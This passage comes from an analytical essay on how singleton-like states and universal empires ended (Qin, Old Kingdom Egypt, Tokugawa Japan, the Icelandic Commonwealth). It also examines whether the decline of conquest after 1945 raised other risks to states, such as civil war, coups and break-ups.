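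Break-ups raise another difficulty because they create states that a neighbour can then conquer. In Bennett's computer model of Europe, Asia and North Africa between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE, a state breaks into two when its warrior elite outgrows the land available to support it. Each half has roughly half the army, so neighbours can take land that the old state could defend. About 30% of the model's states ended by breaking up, and neighbours annexed the rest.

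Some of the states in that 70% existed only because an earlier state had broken up. If a large state splits in two and neighbours annex both halves, this counts as two conquests and one internal breakdown, although the breakdown came first and made the conquests easier. All the largest empires in the model broke up from within. This follows partly from the model's rule that the elite keeps growing after a state stops expanding, since few neighbours can conquer a large state before that growth splits it. The model also leaves out nomadic conquests of farming states, so it could not reproduce the conquest of China in 1644.

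The best rule for the subtraction argument is to ask how long the state would have lasted if it had never had the rival. For the Ming, this means starting in 1618 or earlier and removing both the Manchu army and the war taxes. The dynasty might still have fallen to rebellion later, so the answer should be a length of time. A yes or no would treat a gain of ten years the same as a gain of three hundred. Lists of how states ended do not record these extra years, and survival statistics can estimate them only by assuming how the causes are related. States that had no strong neighbours offer more direct evidence.

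## How universal empires and isolated states ended

No past state has ruled everyone it knew about. Even Rome, the usual example of a universal empire, had the Picts, the larger German tribes and the Parthian Empire on its borders (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007, *The Balance of Power in World History*). States such as Qin China, Old Kingdom Egypt, Tokugawa Japan and medieval Iceland came closer to being singletons, either because they had conquered every neighbour of their own strength or because deserts or the sea kept other powers away.

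### Qin China

The kingdom of Qin conquered the last of its six rivals in 221 BCE and became what *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run* (Dincecco and Wang 2018) calls the first unitary state in China. It abolished feudal titles and sent its own officials to run the districts. It also imposed a single script and currency, and standardised weights, measures and the axle lengths of carts. Most European states did not standardise weights and measures within their borders until after 1789.

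The First Emperor died in 210 BCE while touring the east. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later under the next dynasty, the chief minister Li Si and the eunuch Zhao Gao hid the death, forged an order telling the eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne. The following year, rain delayed a party of 900 conscripts on their way to a northern garrison. Sima Qian says they faced death for arriving late and so had nothing to lose by rebelling. He may have exaggerated, because a Qin legal text from a tomb at Shuihudi sets only a fine for arriving late for labour service, though the rules for soldiers may have been harsher.

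Within months, rebels had revived the old kingdoms. Meanwhile, the court was killing its own leaders. Zhao Gao had Li Si executed in 208 and forced the young emperor to kill himself in 207, the year the main Qin army surrendered to the rebel general Xiang Yu. The last Qin ruler soon surrendered too, about 15 years after unification.

No foreign army took part in Qin's collapse. The main outsiders were the Xiongnu, nomads on the northern steppe, who moved back into their lost pastures once Qin was falling apart. They may have contributed indirectly, because Qin kept a very large army on that frontier and conscripted men to fill it. But Qin also conscripted men for roads, palaces and the First Emperor's tomb, so the absence of the Xiongnu would have removed only some of the burden.

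Qin's recent rivals were a bigger problem. It had conquered Chu, the largest of them, only 14 years before the mutiny, and Xiang Yu came from a family of Chu generals. Qin had abolished the other kingdoms, but many of their nobles and soldiers were still alive. A singleton that had conquered its competitors could face the same danger in its first decades. Scheffer and colleagues found that states are usually safest when young, but this may not hold for a state that has just conquered its equals.

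### Old Kingdom Egypt

The Old Kingdom lasted much longer, from 2686 to 2160 BCE. *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) takes these dates from the Egyptologist Ian Shaw. Kings had ruled a united Egypt for about four centuries before the Old Kingdom began. Deserts protected the Nile valley on both sides, and the peoples of Nubia, Libya and Palestine could raid it but were too weak to conquer it.

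Egypt's kings governed through provincial officials. During the Fifth and Sixth Dynasties, more of these officials settled in their provinces, passed their posts to their sons and built their tombs there instead of near the king's pyramid. Pepi II, the last important king of the period, came to the throne as a child and ruled for at least 60 years. A series of short-lived kings followed him, and by about 2160 BCE rival dynasties at Herakleopolis and Thebes controlled different parts of the country.

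Scholars disagree about how much drought contributed to this. Barbara Bell argued in *The Dark Ages in Ancient History* (1971) that a run of very low Nile floods caused famine and brought down the government. Her evidence includes the tomb inscription of Ankhtifi, a governor in the south, who claimed that all of Upper Egypt was dying of hunger and that people were eating their children. Lake and river sediments from several regions also point to a dry period around 2200 BCE.

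In *The First Intermediate Period* (2005), Nadine Moeller questioned this account. The climate had been getting drier for a long time, and governors who described famines wanted credit for feeding their people. Ankhtifi also lived after the kings had lost much of their control, so his inscription is better evidence of conditions during the break-up than of its cause. A weak central government may have turned poor floods into famine, since moving grain between provinces required officials who would obey it. The dates of the drought and of the last kings are both uncertain by decades or more, so it is hard to tell which came first.

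The dispute makes little difference to the subtraction argument. Drought and disloyal governors can both bring down a state without rivals, so the Old Kingdom would count as an internal breakdown either way. But the dispute matters for a singleton with better food storage and transport, which would be safer from drought than from its own governors.

### Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa family defeated its main opponents at Sekigahara in 1600 and took the title of shogun, or military ruler, three years later. The emperor stayed in Kyoto and had very little power. About 260 lords kept their own domains, taxes and soldiers, but each had to spend alternating periods in Edo, the shogun's capital, and leave his family there as hostages. After a rebellion at Shimabara in 1637–38, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries.

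Japan was never completely closed. Dutch and Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki, and two domains handled contacts with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands. China was large enough to be a peer rival but did not try to invade during this period. No European power had both the means and the wish to invade until the nineteenth century.

In July 1853 four American warships commanded by Matthew Perry arrived in Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate signed a treaty in 1854 and, without the emperor's approval, a broader commercial treaty in 1858. This let its opponents accuse it of weakness and disloyalty. Two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, tried to resist the foreigners and suffered naval bombardments in 1863 and 1864. They then bought modern weapons from foreign merchants, formed a secret alliance in 1866 and turned on the shogunate. The last shogun resigned in November 1867, his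 army lost a battle outside Kyoto in January 1868, and Edo surrendered that spring.

Both domains had been on the losing side at Sekigahara. The Tokugawa let them keep large territories and armies, so the shogunate had potential internal enemies for more than 260 years. Famine in the 1830s and an uprising in Osaka in 1837 did not unite them against it. Without the foreign ships, the shogunate would probably have lasted at least several more decades, though its finances were poor and the lords had less and less reason to fear it.

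The shogunate fell partly from external causes, as in the mixed cases of Rome and the Ming. The arrival of foreign governments discredited the shogun and their merchants armed his enemies, but those governments did not overthrow him. Only the regime ended, and Japan kept its independence, its emperor and most of its territory.

### The Icelandic Commonwealth

Medieval Iceland had no rival state on the island, and nearly a thousand kilometres of open sea separated it from Norway. The evidence is unusually good for such a remote place, because Icelanders wrote down their laws and detailed accounts of the thirteenth-century feuds, some of them by eyewitnesses. From about 930, chieftains met every summer at the Althing, an assembly that made laws and judged disputes. There was no king, army or police force, so whoever won a case had to enforce the judgment himself. The Commonwealth was therefore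 barely a state, but it resembles one of Bostrom's more unusual examples of a singleton, a code that everyone follows and enforces.

The arrangement depended on many chieftains having roughly equal strength. By the early thirteenth century about half a dozen families had acquired nearly all the chieftaincies, and they fought one another for about 40 years. King Haakon IV of Norway made several of their leaders his retainers and told them to bring the island under his rule. He never sent an invasion force. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders agreed to pay him tax and accept him as king. The surviving text of the agreement also provides for six ships to sail from Norway in each of the next two summers, which suggests that the island depended heavily on Norwegian trade.

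The Norwegian king mainly affected who won. Without Norway, one of the families might well have made itself a royal house, which would also have ended the Commonwealth.

| | Duration | Outsiders | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin China | 221–206 BCE, 15 years | Nomads on the northern frontier, no peer state | Forged succession, mutiny, revival of the conquered kingdoms | A similar empire under the Han after 4 years |
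| Old Kingdom Egypt | 2686–2160 BCE, 526 years | Raiders from neighbouring lands, no peer state | Stronger provincial governors, weak kings, possibly drought, then division | A reunited kingdom after about 105 years |
| Tokugawa Japan | 1603–1868, 265 years | China nearby, Western navies from the 1850s | Foreign demands, loss of prestige, revolt by two domains | A more centralised government almost at once |
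| Icelandic Commonwealth | 930–1262, about 332 years | Norway, across the sea | Concentration of power, civil war, submission to the Norwegian king | No similar order, and no sovereign state until 1918 |

A palace coup alone did not end any of the four states, which fits the records of rulers, where most coups leave the state in place. Each state lost to people who had land, followers or offices of their own, or who could revive an older state. Although the four were chosen for their lack of rivals, outsiders played a substantial part in two of the endings and no direct part in the other two.

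### Conflict in a unified region and a divided one

Dincecco and Wang calculate that from 1000 to 1799 Europe had nearly 85 sovereign states on average, while China had only 1.5. They counted 856 major land conflicts in Europe and 1,468 in China over the same period. The vast majority in Europe were battles or sieges between rival states, while more than 65% in China were rebellions and civil wars. Regional elites led over 20% of all the conflicts there, and another 30% were mass revolts.

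Some of this difference comes from how people label wars. A fight between Castile and Aragon was external because each had its own king, while a fight between two Chinese governors was internal because both served the same emperor. If a conqueror had united Europe and people there had kept fighting as often, many of their external wars would have been counted as internal. The percentages alone therefore cannot show that unity causes rebellion.

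The absolute numbers are more informative. Sixty-five per cent of 1,468 is about 950, so China had more internal conflicts than Europe had conflicts of every kind. But China had more people for most of the period, so the gap per head is smaller. The Chinese conflicts come from a catalogue compiled by the Nanjing Military Academy and the European ones from the works of two military historians, although Dincecco and Wang consider the coverage broadly comparable.

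Unity did not free China from foreign wars either. Dincecco and Wang cite the economic historian Philip Hoffman's estimate that early modern China was fighting an interstate war in 56% of years, compared with 53% for England and 52% for France. But more than 80% of China's external conflicts were with steppe nomads, while a European state could face attack from several directions.

Among these conflicts, the external ones seem to have been more dangerous to the dynasties. Between 1000 and 1799 the main Chinese dynasty fell or lost the north of the country four times. The Jin took the north from the Song in 1127, the Mongols conquered the south by 1279, Chinese rebels drove out the Mongol Yuan dynasty in 1368, and the Ming fell to rebels and Manchus in 1644. Conquest accounts for two of the four losses, or three if the Ming count as conquered, although at most about 510 of the 1,468 conflicts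 were external. Most rebellions failed, and on these figures an external conflict was between two and six times as likely as an internal one to cause such a loss. With only four cases the ratio is very rough, but it suggests that internal conflicts made up a smaller share of the risk than their 65% share of all conflicts.

The Scholar's Stage's *Why Didn't China Give Birth to Democracy?* praises the data but argues that categories developed for Western history sometimes fit China poorly. The objection is to the article's political argument, but it also applies to the word "internal". The Song and the Jin both ruled large Chinese populations and claimed to be the legitimate dynasty, so the wars between them could be classed as foreign wars or as a long civil war.

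In Dincecco and Wang's own explanation, whether a ruler shares power depends on whether elites can leave. In their model, a ruler needs tax money for defence and can either seize it from the elites or offer them political rights in return. The elites can move abroad, contest the demand or accept it. In a divided region they can credibly threaten to move to a neighbouring state, and the ruler needs their loyalty because attacks may come from any side. In a unified region they have nowhere to go, so the ruler can take the money without sharing power. Dincecco and Wang suggest that Chinese emperors used the threat of rebellion to strengthen their means of coercion.

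Nobody could leave a singleton that ruled the whole world, so on this model its subjects would have less bargaining power than those of a European king, and more of their discontent might lead to revolt. Revolts would not necessarily make the singleton short-lived, since China had hundreds of them in these eight centuries and remained one state, or close to it, for most of that time.

### How often one power dominated, and what ended it

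Political scientists long expected domination by one power to be rare, because threatened states should combine against any state that becomes too strong. Much of the evidence for this came from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) presents eight case studies of other systems, which together cover more than 2,000 years, and finds no general tendency towards a balance of power. The introduction to the related book by Kaufman and colleagues describes hegemony as the outcome "over and over again" in these cases, which include Assyria, Rome, ancient India, China before the Qin unification and the Americas before European rule.

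The result does not show how common domination was everywhere, since several of the systems are well known because one state took them over. But long periods under one state were clearly possible. By Levine and Modica's dates, China was under one state for 72% of the time from 221 BCE to 2013, and Egypt for 87% from 2686 to 1069 BCE.

Hegemony also requires much less control than being a singleton does. Kaufman and colleagues define it as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and they class a system as hierarchic if one state dominates most of it. A hegemon's subordinate states may therefore have their own armies, and other states may be independent and beyond its reach. As a result, the history of how hegemons fell will overstate the danger that outsiders pose to a singleton.

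Their introduction gives several reasons why domination might fail. Expansion can bring an empire into contact with new peoples, who then build states to resist it. Weapons and methods of government spread from the strongest state to others. People who are attached to a local identity rebel more often, and an empire that cannot administer its conquests gains little strength from them. Only the first reason requires people outside the empire, so a world government would eventually escape it, but people in its provinces could still copy its weapons and resent its rule.

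Assyria's fall combined several of these causes. The Assyrian kings had repeatedly struggled to control Babylonia, their richest possession. After Ashurbanipal died, around 630 BCE, rivals fought over the throne and Babylonia broke away. The Babylonians then allied with the Medes, a people from Iran, and together they destroyed the Assyrian capital, Nineveh, in 612. The rebellion came from inside the empire, but without the Medes, the Assyrians might have put it down as they had earlier Babylonian revolts.

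The Maurya Empire in India ended more purely from internal causes. It covered most of the subcontinent under Ashoka, who died around 232 BCE. Provinces broke away under his successors, and around 185 BCE a general killed the last emperor and founded a new dynasty that ruled what remained. Greek kings from Bactria invaded the north-west at about the same time, but the empire had already shrunk greatly by then.

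### Whether a similar state re-formed

A political order that returns soon after it collapses is less fragile than the lifespan of each dynasty suggests. The Qin dynasty lasted 15 years, but four years after it fell, Liu Bang, a former village official, defeated the other rebel leaders and founded the Han dynasty. The Han kept much of Qin's law and administration, but at first they put kings in charge of the eastern half of the country. The emperor broke these kings' power only after several of them rebelled in 154 BCE.

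Levine and Modica list the gaps between periods of unified rule in three regions. China had five, of 15, 369, 54, 152 and 38 years. Egypt had two of about a century each, and Persia had two of 80 and 110 years. The median of the nine is 100 years. The dates are rather coarse. They list no gap between Qin and Han because they start the Han in 206 BCE, while the civil war was still going on, and they count all of 220 to 589 CE as divided, although the Western Jin reunited China for a few decades after 280.

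All nine gaps ended in reunification, but this was almost guaranteed because Levine and Modica chose China, Egypt and Persia as examples of places where single states ruled for long periods. Western Europe, by contrast, never reunified for long after the western Roman Empire fell. Charlemagne's empire broke up in the ninth century, and Dincecco and Wang cite the historian Charles Tilly's estimate that Europe had at least 200 independent states by 1500. Iceland's Commonwealth did not return either.

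One possible reason for the difference is how far the inhabitants had come to see themselves as one people. The sociologist W. G. Runciman distinguished empires, in which a central society dominates others without absorbing them, from large single societies. In a 2011 essay, which Heller excerpts in *Runciman on Empire's improbable perpetuity*, he argued that no empire lasts forever "or anything like it", while large societies often survive long internal conflicts and defeats in war. China may have been turning from an empire into a large society during its early centuries of unity. But Rome gave citizenship to nearly all free inhabitants in 212 CE, and its western provinces still split up. Pressure from the steppe may also have helped China reunite. If so, a singleton with no outside rivals could not count on the same recovery.

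The value of re-formation depends on what was supposed to last. If the aim is for a single authority to prevent wars between states, a gap of a few years followed by a similar government may be tolerable. But a successor with different goals would not replace a singleton meant to act as a guardian, and even a short gap could be fatal if it left competing factions with dangerous weapons. In the Chinese and Egyptian cases, one faction had to defeat the others before unity returned. The break-up of a singleton would create the rivals it had lacked and make conquest possible again.

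### Which way the flaws push the estimate

The four orders in the table existed for a total of 1,138 years and ended four times. If they all faced the same constant risk of ending, it would be about 0.35% a year, which gives a mean life of 285 years. Counting only the two endings in which foreigners played no direct part halves the risk to 0.18% a year and doubles the mean life to 569 years.

Four endings are far too few to support numbers like these. Such a small sample does not bias the average, but it makes it very imprecise. Even if we make the generous assumption that the hazard is constant, a 95% interval for the mean life runs from about 130 to about 1,040 years. Dropping Egypt lowers the average from 285 years to 204, while starting Egypt's count at its first unification, around 3100 BCE, raises it to nearly 390. These changes are as large as many of the effects that the subtraction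 argument is supposed to measure.

Choosing cases in hindsight can bias the estimate either way. A state usually has to last for some time before historians describe it as isolated or as a universal empire. Short-lived attempts to unite a region are often recorded as failed conquests or not at all, and leaving them out makes rule without rivals look safer than it was. Qin was short-lived but is still recorded as an empire, because it had united all of China and the dynasty that replaced it wrote its history. But writers interested in collapse also prefer cases with dramatic endings, which makes such states look more fragile than they were. The bias toward long-lived states is probably stronger among these four cases, since three of them lasted more than 250 years.

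Han writers had a motive to portray Qin as cruel and doomed, because its failure justified their own dynasty. Readers who believe them too readily will blame Qin's fall on bad government and underestimate how dangerous the first years after a conquest are for any ruler. The Tokugawa shogunate is also easy to misjudge, because it fell so soon after Perry's arrival that it looks as if it had been about to collapse anyway. It had been remarkably stable for two centuries.

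All four had some contact with outsiders, which mostly makes them look more fragile than a true singleton. The clearest example is Japan, where foreign pressure started the crisis and foreign guns helped to end it. Norway hastened the end of the Icelandic Commonwealth, and frontier duty may have added to the anger in Qin. Outsiders could instead make these states look more stable than a singleton if fear of foreigners helped to keep people loyal. There is little sign of that in Iceland, or in Japan before the 1850s, when few people had reason to expect an invasion. Japan's long peace is some evidence that an order can last for centuries without an outside enemy to hold it together, provided that the centre can watch its most powerful subjects.

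The old empires also had poor communications, so they were probably more fragile than a modern order would be. Dincecco and Wang note that the Chinese government struggled to monitor distant officials. As Runciman pointed out, a governor needs enough power to control his province, but if he has too much, the centre can no longer control him. Zhao Tuo, a Qin official in the far south, closed the mountain passes during the revolts and made himself king. His kingdom of Nanyue survived until the Han conquered it in 111 BCE. Telephones, satellites and surveillance would have made breaking away much harder. An artificial ruler that could run every province itself might not need governors.

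But faster communications also help the opposition. Dincecco and Wang suggest that a centralised state can make domestic politics more contentious, because it gives people across the territory a common target and a reason to act together. In 209 BCE news of the mutiny travelled no faster than a horse, yet rebels revived the old kingdoms within months. With modern communications a revolt could spread across the world in a day. How poor communications bias the ancient cases therefore depends on who would control the singleton's network. If the singleton could monitor and block messages, the ancient cases overstate its risk, perhaps by a lot. If its subjects could organise freely, the cases may overstate the danger from distant governors and understate the danger from mass revolt.

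## What happened when conquest became rare after 1945

Very few states have ever been without rivals, but since 1945 almost all states have been much safer from conquest than their predecessors were, while coups, revolts and secessions have continued. The period is therefore the closest thing in history to an experiment in removing one cause of state death. The subtraction argument would be weakened if the risk of internal breakdown rose once conquest became rare, an effect known as hazard substitution.

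The decline of conquest after 1945 coincided with the arrival of nuclear weapons, the Cold War and the end of the European empires. Each of these could have affected coups and civil wars directly, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the decline in conquest.

### How far conquest fell

Fazal writes in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that a state disappeared about every three years from 1816 to 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. That makes roughly 43 deaths among 65 states, or 0.5% a year for each state. If 70% of those deaths were violent, as in her 2004 article, the rate of violent death was about 0.36% a year. The true rate may have been higher, because the Correlates of War list had far fewer than 65 states for much of the nineteenth century.

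Four cases since 1945 could count as violent deaths. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but lost it seven months later. Fazal also includes the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, although the United States claimed no territory in either country. Four deaths in 80 years, among an average of about 150 states, is a rate of 0.03% a year, less than a tenth of the earlier rate.

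Some of this may be luck. *Hemoclysm Working Paper* sets out the argument that massive wars are so rare that several decades without one do not prove that the danger has fallen. If a war between great powers broke out at random once every 50 years on average, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would still be 20%. But luck of this kind cannot explain why smaller conquests stopped too, which did not require a war between great powers. European powers had taken over most of Africa while at peace with one another.

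Decolonisation created more than a hundred new states, many with small armies and little money, and their neighbours have annexed hardly any of them. A lack of easy targets is therefore unlikely to explain why conquest became rare.

### Why states stopped annexing one another

Fazal attributes the decline of conquest mainly to a norm, or shared standard of behaviour, against taking another state's territory by force. Early versions appeared in the League of Nations Covenant of 1919 and the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928. *Might Unmakes Right* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2025) traces the modern prohibition to the 1928 pact. The UN Charter repeated the norm in 1945, and newly independent countries made similar commitments when they founded the Arab League and the Organisation of African Unity.

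Fazal thinks the norm against conquest took hold because other conditions favoured it. The United States came out of the war much stronger than its allies and wanted to enforce it. Nuclear weapons gave the great powers a new reason to avoid fighting each other, and growing trade let countries obtain foreign resources without seizing them.

These changes came within a few years of one another, so their effects are hard to separate. Trade is probably the weakest explanation by itself, since the European powers traded heavily with one another before 1914 and continued to annex territory. Nuclear weapons explain why the superpowers were careful with each other, but not why Tanzania left Uganda independent after invading it and overthrowing Idi Amin in 1979. The norm would explain Tanzania's choice, but so would the difficulty of ruling a hostile population. About half of the states that died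 violently after 1816 later came back, according to Fazal, and nationalist resistance made this more likely.

Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, doubts that the norm did much. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he found that attempts to conquer entire states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. More recent attackers tend to seize a small area quickly and hope the other side will not fight for it. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

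If a norm against taking territory had caused the decline, these small seizures should have declined too. Altman concludes that states specifically avoid aggression likely to start a war. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* reports an earlier version of his count, with 82 land grabs since 1945 and two cases in which a threat alone won territory. Immediate attempts to retake lost land count as separate grabs. His book *Taking Territory* (2026) covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network.

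Altman and Lee add in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (2022) that the value of the land or the ethnicity of its inhabitants explains few of the conquest attempts since 1945. They argue that many began with military officers who hoped to advance their careers by being seen to take territory.

Altman's evidence is strong against the existence of a norm that protects all territory, but weaker against one that protects the existence of states. Fear of war can explain why a government doesn't invade its neighbour, but not why governments that had already invaded and won, like Tanzania's, left the defeated state in place.

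States also refrained from some conquests before 1945. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, shows that European states took no territory from one another's established colonies between 1815 and 1914, although they fought 18 wars within Europe. Britain and Russia came close to war over Panjdeh, on the Afghan frontier, in 1885, and Britain and France over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898, but both crises ended peacefully. Meanwhile, the same governments were conquering African and Asian states, whose sovereignty they did not accept.

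Rivals can therefore restrain themselves without nuclear weapons or American enforcement, but they may extend that restraint to only some states. Goettlich thinks governments are more likely to change how they apply the present rule against conquest than to abandon it.

### Whether conquest is returning

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the first attempt since Iraq's attack on Kuwait to take over a whole internationally recognised state. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of new figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, reports at least 94,700 deaths in the war in 2025, about 62% of all battle deaths worldwide that year.

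Ukraine has had persistent trouble finding enough soldiers, but Just Security notes that this has not led to Russian breakthroughs. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Stephen Wertheim said that an American 28-point peace plan in late 2025 made many concessions to Russia. Ukraine, its European allies and Russia all sought changes to the plan. By the end of 2025 Ukraine had lost a good deal of territory in the war but remained independent.

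*Conquests Are Back* (Fazal 2025) argues that the norm against conquest is crumbling. Fazal expects attempts as large as Russia's invasion of Ukraine to remain rare, and worries more about small seizures that provoke little response. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 met fairly weak resistance and may have encouraged the 2022 invasion. Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 drew hardly any response. She thinks the norm still has some force, because governments that break it feel obliged to make excuses. Vladimir Putin claims that Ukraine is not a real state, and Rwanda denies backing the M23 rebels who have taken territory in eastern Congo.

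Fazal and Altman therefore expect much the same kind of seizure in the near future, but they disagree about whether it is new and what it might lead to. If the norm has been protecting states, each small seizure that goes unpunished makes the conquest of a whole state more likely. But small seizures can continue for decades without leading to anything larger, as they already have, if states have been protected by fear of war. Most borders were also settled long ago, and governments seldom reopen a border dispute after a few decades of peace.

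Wars between states have become more common. Uppsala counted two such conflicts in 2023 and eight in 2025, the most since its series began in 1946. They include fighting between Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Syria. But Uppsala counts any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, which is usually far too little fighting to threaten a state's existence. Violent state death has not yet returned to anything like its pre-1945 rate, which would eliminate about seven of today's states every ten years.

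### Civil wars, failed states and coups

Civil war increased after 1945, and the Center for Systemic Peace's *Global Conflict Trends* describes the rise during the Cold War as dramatic and continuous. In 1992, the worst year, almost 30% of countries with more than 500,000 people had some form of major political violence. By 2010 the share had fallen to just over 13%.

The number of civil wars under way rose during the Cold War mostly because wars lasted longer. The number starting each year did not increase much. If four civil wars begin each year and each lasts five years, about 20 will be under way at any time; if each lasts ten years, about 40 will be. An average of 3.85 civil wars began each year during the Cold War and 3.28 afterwards. With roughly 120 countries in the first period and 160 in the second, a country's chance of a new civil war fell from about 3.2% a year to 2.1%.

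This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that civil war simply replaced conquest as a threat to states. Conquest was rare throughout, but civil war increased for 45 years and then declined sharply, so something else must have caused much of the change. The figures also begin in 1946, so they can't be compared with the period when conquest was common.

The sociologist Ann Hironaka has suggested that less conquest could mean longer civil wars. As Fazal summarises her argument, governments that would once have settled a dispute by taking territory instead intervened in a weak neighbour's civil war and prolonged it. South Africa did this in Angola in the 1980s. A singleton would have no such neighbours, so its civil wars might be shorter.

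Internal conflicts are again numerous. States were involved in a record 65 conflicts in 2025, and 57 of these were between a government and rebels in its own country, according to WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*. But the 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, about 18% of the world's states, according to Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026). That is a smaller share than in the Center for Systemic Peace's data for 1992, even though Uppsala's data for 2025 include much smaller conflicts. Part of the record comes from countries with several rebellions at once.

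The complete collapse of a central government has been rarer. Somalia's collapsed in 1991, and those of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zaire came close during the 1990s. Libya and Yemen have each had rival governments for much of the time since 2014. All six states still exist (Zaire is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). In the nineteenth century a neighbour or a European empire might well have taken over a country without a working government, so failed states may be easier to find now partly because other states no longer take them over.

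Coups have become less common. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. That is almost four successful coups a year, and most of them happened before the end of the Cold War. The number rose again after 2020. Soldiers took power eight times in six African countries between August 2020 and August 2023, in Myanmar in 2021, in Madagascar in October 2025, and in Guinea-Bissau the following month. These 11 coups in six years average just under two a year, about half the 1950 to 2010 rate, even though there are now more states.

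In December 2025 an attempted coup in Benin failed after Nigeria sent aircraft to help the government. In August 2026 young soldiers in Niger, angry about the army's losses to jihadist militants, took officers hostage at an air base in the capital and fought the presidential guard for most of a day. Russia's Africa Corps gave the ruling junta air and ground support, AP (2026) reported. Analysts quoted in Legit.ng's *Recent Nigerien Coup Attempt* disagreed over whether the soldiers were attempting a coup. Foreign forces helped save both governments, although Niger's had itself taken power in a coup in 2023. A government with no foreign allies would have had to defeat these soldiers by itself.

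### The break-up of three federations

The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia all broke up in 1991 and 1992. In the Soviet Union, a failed coup by hardliners in August 1991 destroyed much of the central government's remaining authority. More than 90% of voters in Ukraine chose independence on 1 December, and a week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the union. Slovenia and Croatia left Yugoslavia in June 1991, and the wars that followed killed well over 100,000 people. The Czech and Slovak governments negotiated a peaceful separation during 1992 without a referendum.

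No foreign army caused any of these break-ups, but foreign rivalry had some influence on the Soviet one. The arms race with the United States had been very expensive for the much poorer Soviet economy. Yet the American government did not try to break up the country. President George H. W. Bush warned Ukraine's parliament against "suicidal nationalism" four months before the referendum on independence.

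Greater safety from conquest probably made separation more attractive. A small country that expects its neighbours to attack has good reason to stay in a large federation with a large army. If conquest is rare, it gives up less by leaving. Fazal similarly says of decolonisation that statehood became more valuable because leaders of new countries could expect to keep it. This is a plausible form of hazard substitution, and it would apply to a singleton's provinces if they expected their new neighbours not to attack them.

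If the effect were large, break-ups should have become more common after 1945. The table lists three major ones before that year (Gran Colombia around 1830, the Federal Republic of Central America around 1840 and Austria-Hungary in 1918) and three after it. The later three include the Soviet Union, although Butcher and Griffiths treat Russia as the same state as the Soviet Union.

| | 1816–1945 | 1946–2025 |
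|---|---|---|
| Average number of states | about 65 | about 150 |
| Violent state deaths | about 30 (0.36% a year) | 4 (0.03% a year) |
| Major dissolutions | 3 (0.04% a year) | 3 (0.03% a year) |

The rate of dissolution did not rise after 1945. Only three states dissolved in that period, so the 95% interval for the later rate extends up to about 0.07% a year, 0.04 percentage points above the earlier rate. The rate of violent death fell by about 0.33 points, so even at that upper limit, the rise in dissolution would offset only about an eighth of the fall in violent death. The real uncertainty is larger because the three break-ups were not independent of one another.

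*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), another chapter of Lemke's book, counts state deaths more broadly and finds that the death rate of sovereign states in the developing world did not fall after 1945. Other causes may therefore have replaced conquest.

This is the best evidence for hazard substitution, but most of the developing countries that existed after 1945 had previously been colonies. Comparing the periods before and after 1945 therefore largely means comparing different groups of states. Lemke might also have found the same results if conquest had not been a large part of the danger to the few recognised states outside Europe and North America before the war.

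### Why weak states survived

In *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (1982), the political scientists Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg argued that many African states had survived because other states recognized them, even though their governments could not control their territory. A state can exist in practice, by governing its people, or in law, because other states accept it. Governments in Chad, Uganda and Zaire had at times lost control of large areas, but their states kept their borders and their seats at the United Nations. Biafra, which broke away from Nigeria in 1967, had an army and a working government, but only a handful of countries recognized it, and Nigeria reconquered it in 1970.

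Lemke found that state death became less common after 1945 even among unrecognised territorial contenders. Gleditsch likewise notes that the post-war sovereignty norm seems to have lowered their death rate more than that of sovereign states. Recognition can help a weak government by bringing loans, aid and legal arms purchases, but if it were the main protection, the death rate of sovereign states should have fallen more. One possible reason the contenders' rate fell further is that they had been in much more danger to begin with, because European empires conquered so many of them.

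Boaz Atzili argues in *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors* (2012) that fixed borders can also keep weak states weak. A ruler who fears invasion needs a capable army, a tax system to pay for it and some loyalty from the population. If the borders are safe, he can do without all three, and he may prefer a weak army because a strong one could overthrow him. The country then has little defence against rebels, who may also cross its borders and cause trouble for its neighbours.

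Fazal gives Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire as an example. Mobutu didn't need a strong army to defend his borders and could concentrate on taking the country's wealth. In 1996 Rwanda and Uganda backed a rebellion in the east, and Zaire's unpaid and badly led soldiers mostly fled. The rebels crossed a country nearly as large as western Europe in about seven months and took the capital in May 1997. They changed the government and the country's name but not its borders.

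Zaire illustrates Atzili's argument well, but he expects fixed borders to do harm mainly where the state was weak from the start. Safe borders do not always produce weak states. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has since been one of the most stable countries in Latin America, and Botswana has been well governed since independence. Many African states became independent with very few trained officials, so it is hard to tell how much of their later weakness came from safe borders and how much from colonial rule.

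No rival could conquer a singleton, so its rulers might neglect their institutions, as Mobutu did. They would still need to guard against revolt, and unlike him, they could not rely on foreign loans or troops if their revenue failed.

### What else changed

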